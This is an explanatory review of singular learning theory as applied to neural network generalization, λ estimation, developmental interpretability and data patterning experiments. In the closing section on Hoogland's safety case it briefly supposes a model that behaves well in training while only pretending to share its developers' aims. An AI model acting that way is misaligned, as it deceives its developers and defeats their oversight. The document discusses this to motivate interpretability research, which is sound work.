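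In his own explanation, Skalse argues that if a network's weights are set at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls exponentially with its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Gradient descent behaves roughly like a random draw from the weights that fit the training data, so it usually finds a simple function. He thinks SLT needs the same assumption about how weights map to functions, and that this assumption makes the algebraic geometry unnecessary.

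One commenter found a similar gap in this account. It doesn't explain why neural networks give a high probability to so many of the simple functions that people care about. Any mapping that is easy to describe gives complex functions a low probability, and that includes polynomial fitting, which can generalize very badly.

Another commenter tried to connect low λ with simplicity in neural networks. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data and a network with four units learns from them. The second network can fit the data with the spare unit's outgoing weights set to zero and its incoming weights free, or with one unit's work split between two identical units in any proportion. Data from a four-unit network would require all four units and remove this freedom, so λ would be higher. Skalse agreed that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but objected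 that showing this takes extra assumptions about networks, which SLT's general theorems don't supply.

### Murfet's reply

Murfet answered by splitting the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalize at all, when criteria like the BIC suggest that it shouldn't. He thinks SLT comes close to settling this, although he lists some unresolved issues, such as whether the large-n limit is appropriate in practice. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. He said that SLT's results were far from answering this, but they do reduce it to the question of why networks have low L, λ and ν on such data.

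Skalse said he could not have described his own criticism better. He finds the first part less mysterious than Murfet does, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and so has no trouble with very large model classes. They still disagree about how much the narrowing is worth. The narrowing is a real result, because the definition of λ does not involve prediction error, but all the facts about networks and data still have to be found.

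Murfet also called Skalse's criticism of how SLT's supporters had presented the theory fair. He had met people, some of them at an SLT meeting in Berkeley, who believed that it had resolved the second part. He said that, for now, he thought SLT's value lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. The summary of Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, still credits SLT with explaining "why neural networks generalize".

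### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The theorems are about Bayesian learners, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights. The two methods can give different results, for example when the loss is a²b². Starting from a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, gradient descent with small steps stops near a = 0.89 and b = 0, where the loss is zero. A Bayesian posterior spreads along both axes and is densest where they cross.

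In his January 2023 introduction, Hoogland called this mismatch his biggest source of doubt about SLT. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, a reply to Skalse, Foré suggested making a table of what people want from a theory and what SLT currently covers. Oddly, Skalse worries least about the mismatch. He thinks experiments show that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling, while Murfet suspects that the two differ more than Skalse thinks.

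In 2026, someone on LessWrong asked whether SLT had already explained why gradient descent generalizes. A defender of the theory said it had not. SLT shows that very large Bayesian models need not generalize poorly, which does not sufficiently explain why real networks generalize well. The defender expected the gap to narrow, because the posterior probabilities of different regions would turn out to determine much of where gradient descent ends up, but said this work remained to be done.

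### How much data the formulas need

Another participant in that discussion objected to the formulas themselves. They argued that generalization means guessing correctly after seeing little data, and that a network may already favour the right function while the terms SLT treats as negligible are still larger than λ log n. The defender replied that physicists routinely use expansions of this kind successfully, and that only experiments can show where this one holds.

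*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a post from June 2026, considers a network with one input and 128 tanh units (units with a smooth S-shaped response) that must learn the zero function. The network has 256 weights. If all 128 outgoing weights are zero, the incoming ones can take any value, so λ is at most 64, and the post gives 64 as the exact value. It then breaks the network's output into components that oscillate more and more and rapidly get smaller. With n examples, a component whose squared size is far below 1/n makes no practical difference. The estimate λ-hat, which comes from sampling weights, roughly counts the components large enough to matter. By this argument, λ-hat could reach 64 only with more data than anyone could ever collect. In the post's sampling experiment, λ-hat grew roughly as the square of log n and was far below 64 at realistic amounts of data.

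But 64 is much too high. With two units instead of 128, the post's reasoning would give λ = 1. Suppose both incoming weights are smaller than some small number s. Since tanh(bx) is close to bx − b³x³/3, the output is about (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x plus a cubic part of size s³ or less. If s³ is about √ε, the cubic part is small enough, and the weights only have to make a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ nearly zero. The volume of such weights is about s² for the incoming pair times √ε/s for the outgoing pair, or ε^(2/3). For small ε this is far more than ε, so λ is at most 2/3. For 128 units, the same calculation gives a λ of at most about 21.7. Making the first ten terms of the series for tanh nearly cancel, instead of only the first, lowers that bound to about 5.7.

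Most of the gap between theory and measurement therefore comes from a wrong theoretical value. The argument about components still holds, and the effect it describes can lower λ-hat below the limit when data are limited.

The effect is clearer in an experiment where the limit is undisputed. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted ordinary polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to inputs from a short interval. These models are regular, so λ should be about half the degree. The measured λ-hat was lower, and it fell further as the interval got shorter. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs creates singularities, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, so the models remain regular. A likelier reason is that x⁵⁰⁰ is so close to zero between −0.5 and 0.5 that its coefficient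 can change enormously with no measurable effect. This lowers λ-hat but not λ, because the effect is not exactly zero.

Theory and measurement agree better where the freedom is exact. Lakkapragada also trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a bottleneck of r intermediate units. The theoretical value is λ = r(200 − r)/2. The curve fitted to the measurements had the right shape, but its coefficients were 13 to 14% too low.

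Dmitry Vaintrob had earlier raised a related problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Almost any small disturbance of the loss destroys its singularities, except those that come from built-in symmetries such as rescaling. Adding 0.000001·(a² + b²) to the loss a²b² raises λ from 1/2 to 1, but would hardly affect a learner with a few thousand examples. In such a case, a measurement at the actual n predicts behaviour better than the limiting λ does.

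*Learning zero* therefore accepts λ-hat and the free energy as sound tools and rejects only the claim that singularities explain what they measure in realistic networks. It proposes combining SLT with mean-field theory, which already describes some large networks at finite n. *From SLT to AIT* instead draws on Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all possible programs. No computer can carry it out, but its guarantees need neither unlimited data nor independent samples. They also extend to data unlike the training set, which standard SLT does not cover. The post aims to derive a similar description for neural networks.

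## From the sequence to developmental interpretability

Hoogland's sequence is mostly about why trained networks predict well. While he was still publishing it, he and several others began using SLT to find out how internal structure forms in a network during training, which they call developmental interpretability.

### Where the agenda came from

In June and July 2023, a few months after the sequence began, researchers met in Berkeley for a conference on SLT and AI alignment. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden (2023) marked its end by publishing a research agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, on 12 July. On 22 October, *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced the organisation that would do much of the work. The sequence's last post came out more than four months after the agenda.

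The agenda therefore can't have grown out of the finished sequence, and both Murfet and Hoogland trace it to Murfet. On AXRP, Murfet recalled that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had emailed to ask how SLT might apply to alignment, and that he had replied that he didn't think it was useful for that. He later changed his mind. By mid-2023 he had outlined how researchers might use SLT's transitions to study structure developing in a network, much as biologists study an embryo, and Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students developed the idea. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland said Murfet "really put forth this agenda". Murfet's group had also mostly finished two of the earliest papers before Timaeus launched, according to the organisation's first progress report, *Timaeus's First Four Months*, and Hoogland is not an author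 of either.

For background, the agenda refers readers to the conference lectures and to *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a series of posts by Liam Carroll. Neither Murfet's account nor Hoogland's mentions the sequence. The sequence may have helped interest alignment researchers in SLT, but it seems to be a companion to the agenda rather than its source.

### The reasoning

Developmental interpretability begins with phase transitions, in which the posterior jumps from a simple region of weights to a more complex and accurate one. Regions differ in which weights are set to zero or tied together, so a jump also changes how the network computes its answers.

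Researchers had already seen sudden changes in ordinary training. The best-known example involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow it again. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once in a text, an induction head will predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". These heads can appear quite abruptly during training, and the model then gets much better at using what came earlier in the text, an ability known as in-context learning.

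Hoogland and his co-authors conjecture that most of these changes are transitions in SLT's sense. If so, measurements of degeneracy at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) would show when something forms. Researchers could then work out what each transition added, instead of decoding the whole finished network at once.

The weakest step is from the posterior to a training run. A single training run resembles a single particle, and physics has no notion of a phase transition for a single particle, as the agenda acknowledges. It argues that the two should still be related because the same loss landscape shapes both the posterior and the training run. As of July 2023, the details had been checked only in a toy model.

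They also listed four ways the plan could fail: most structure might form gradually, transitions might be too frequent to sort through, each transition might involve the whole network, or the resulting structures might never fit together into an account of the final model. They cited evidence against the third possibility, that networks can perform very well even when training is allowed to move the weights in only a small number of directions.

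The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their focus on transitions. He argued that behaviour changes slowly enough between transitions to be extrapolated. Extrapolation fails at the transitions, so safety researchers most need to detect those. Murfet told another commenter that λ seemed to show a transition earlier than training or test performance did, but he didn't know if that was early enough to catch a structure as it started to form.

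Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field when she reviewed it for LessWrong. But she was not convinced that phase transitions should be its central object, and preferred generalization, which SLT might explain with or without transitions. She also named two missing pieces. The first is a link between ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer can carry out at this scale, and an algorithm that computers can run. She suggested that some geometric quantity might determine how long such an algorithm takes, as λ determines how much data a learner needs. The second is an account of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, which Skalse had also asked for. Nobody replied to her or to Wentworth in the thread.

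### How researchers estimate λ

No one can calculate λ for a realistic transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start at the trained weights w* and let a sampler wander nearby, visiting weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·ℓ(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

Here ℓ is the training loss and n is the number of examples. β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and γ sets how strongly it stays close to w*. In practice the sampler is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. The estimate is the average rise in loss, scaled up:

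λ-hat = nβ·(average of ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*))

This works because the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows roughly as ε^λ. If the sampler draws weights with excess loss ε with probability density proportional to exp(−nβε), the average excess loss is about λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For example, if nβ is 1,000 and the loss is a² + b², the average excess loss is 0.001 and λ-hat is 1. If the loss is a² alone and b is free, the average is 0.0005 and λ-hat is 1/2.

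The formula assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss, but researchers apply it throughout training, when w* usually isn't one. For transformers, they also have no true value to check the estimates against. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) say they can't guarantee that the values are correct, but have reason to believe that λ-hat ranks the parts of a network in the right order.

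According to *Timaeus's First Four Months*, one of Timaeus's main uncertainties when it started was whether anyone could estimate SLT's quantities at a useful scale. The best evidence on the accuracy of these estimates comes from deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and whose true λ is known. Zach Furman and Edmund Lau got fairly accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. Murfet said on AXRP that he had expected the method to fail and was surprised by this result. For language models, he trusts changes in λ-hat more than the values themselves, which he thinks are probably wrong.

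### Stages in small transformers

The first large test of the agenda used two models. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They measured λ-hat throughout training and divided each run wherever the curve briefly levelled off. Each run came out in five stages. Then they looked for changes inside the models that matched. This is what they found in the language model:

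| Training steps | What the model acquires |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of a token's position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token, which induction heads depend on |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | Nothing found |

The smaller transformer at first ignored the examples and predicted zero. It then learned to use them, and later got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones.

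λ-hat marked these stages without anyone telling it what to look for, and other training runs divided in similar ways. In the smaller model, standard measures of curvature did not show the same boundaries. But something is changing at almost any point in training, so a search with many measurements is likely to find a match for most stages. The experiment also didn't show that degeneracy causes the changes. Hoogland and colleagues left that to future work, and the version they published in a journal in 2025 no longer has "Drives" in its title.

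The estimate λ-hat fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and again late in the smaller model's training, whereas λ rises in SLT's standard transitions. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but no theory yet explains these stages.

On AXRP, Murfet mentioned preliminary results from a model with 160 million parameters, where the stages looked much the same. He was unsure about very large models. A big model is always learning something, such as the names of US presidents, and this steady progress can hide a transition elsewhere in the network. He expected most transitions to involve only some of the weights and some of the data.

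### Inside the attention heads

Wang and colleagues followed this up in the same 3-million-parameter language model. For each of the 16 attention heads, they froze all the other weights and estimated λ for that head alone throughout training. When they grouped these curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head they had identified separately by studying what each head did. In the second layer, heads with a low estimate tended to follow a simple procedure such as induction or matching brackets, while those with a high estimate had memorized a larger number of common phrases.

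They also compared λ-hat on different kinds of data. The two induction heads had almost the same value on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. That head turned out to specialize in punctuation and special characters, which they confirmed by disabling each head and checking which predictions got worse.

A third set of measurements led researchers to a previously undescribed circuit. λ-hat measurements suggested that heads in the first layer were losing information about simple phrases partway through training. Tests that disabled particular connections indicated that these heads had started to pass information to heads in the second layer, which used it to close nested brackets and quotation marks in the right order. The researchers used λ-hat to decide where to look, but it was not enough on its own to identify the circuit.

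### Compressibility in larger models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, worked at a much larger scale, with models from the Pythia family of up to 6.9 billion parameters. If λ measures complexity, a network with a higher λ should be harder to compress. They derive a rough formula for the number of bits each of a network's d weights needs if the loss may rise by at most ε:

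bits per weight ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

To test the idea, they rounded every weight to one of a limited set of values and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with λ-hat, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The result is encouraging because compression provides a way to check λ-hat without knowing the true λ. It also connects SLT with the compression bounds that Wilson defends. But both quantities rise during training, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated. The fit also leaves out some checkpoints. The experiment doesn't test the formula itself, which is meant for very small ε. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, less than the one bit needed to choose between two values. Urdshals and colleagues say their main limitations are that the estimate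 is sensitive to its settings and probably differs from the true λ.

### From reading structure to steering it

By late 2024, Hoogland described developmental interpretability as one part of a wider programme. The other part, he told Filan, is to hold the weights fixed and study how the geometry around them changes with the data. Murfet and his students would concentrate on theory, and Timaeus on applying it to larger models.

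In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use that second approach to choose training data. They measure how much a feature of the model, such as the loss that depends on one attention head, responds when a particular token counts slightly more in training. They call these responses *susceptibilities* and collect them in a matrix χ. A small change dh in the data then changes the model's structure by dμ = χ·dh. To get a desired change in structure, they use the pseudoinverse of χ to find the smallest dh that produces it.

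Wang and Murfet first tried this on induction heads, again in models with 3 million parameters. They used the susceptibilities to pick out the tokens most closely tied to induction, then multiplied the weight of those tokens in the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models with each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier than usual. Models trained with 4 often had three induction heads, while ordinary models had one or two. The notable part is that the tokens were selected by a measurement, since it isn't surprising that a model won't learn a pattern it never has to predict.

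The second experiment is a better test. A transformer has to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, but its training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each kind. Both solutions have the same loss, so the posterior should favour the one with lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise λ for one solution more than for the other, generated more of them, and trained 100 models on each new dataset.

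On the original data, the models classified the left-out strings correctly 31% of the time on average. Examples meant to make nesting more complex lowered this to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned to count. Examples meant to make counting more complex raised it to 49.7%. Wang and Murfet wanted this increase, but it did not happen for the reason they had predicted. λ-hat fell for both solutions, and it fell more for nesting. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method built on infinitesimal changes.

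The method takes a lot of computation and has so far worked only on small models. Research on reading a model's structure from susceptibilities has gone a little further. Wang and Murfet cite 2026 work by Andrew Gordon and colleagues on a model with 14 million parameters, in which half of the clusters found from susceptibilities matched features that a standard interpretability method had found in a larger model.

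### Hoogland's case for AI safety

In his 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland compared AI with early steam engines. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended better materials, safety valves and pressure tests. A scientific theory of heat came only decades later. He thinks AI is at a similar stage, with guardrails and tests but no theory of when a system will fail.

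His argument for SLT starts from training data. He says most alignment methods are ordinary training methods with different data. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes a model better at mathematics, and reinforcement learning on human preferences makes it more agreeable to people. In his view, data determine a model's internal structure, and that structure determines its behaviour. Two models can behave identically in training and differently once people use them, for instance if one only pretends to share its developers' aims. Interpretability should let developers tell such models apart, and a good enough theory of learning should let them choose data that produce the right one.

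On AXRP, Murfet had described a more specific danger, taken from the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Skills such as arithmetic and planning explain many examples in the data, so training may fix them deeply in a network. The behaviour that developers add later may be shallower and break first when circumstances change. Murfet hoped SLT could eventually measure which structures are robust, but said the work was at an early stage.

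The talk put less emphasis than the sequence on attacking other theories. Hoogland said that SLT had "solved" (his quotation marks) how Bayesian learners generalize to more data of the same kind, and he was more interested in what happens when the data change. He also emphasized phase transitions less than the 2023 agenda had. He still conceded that there is a gap between Bayesian learning and ordinary training, which researchers have to fill by testing the theory's predictions on real networks. In the long term, he hopes developers will be able to specify a model's values and capabilities in advance, as materials scientists do with the properties of some materials. The bracket experiment is the closest to that so far.
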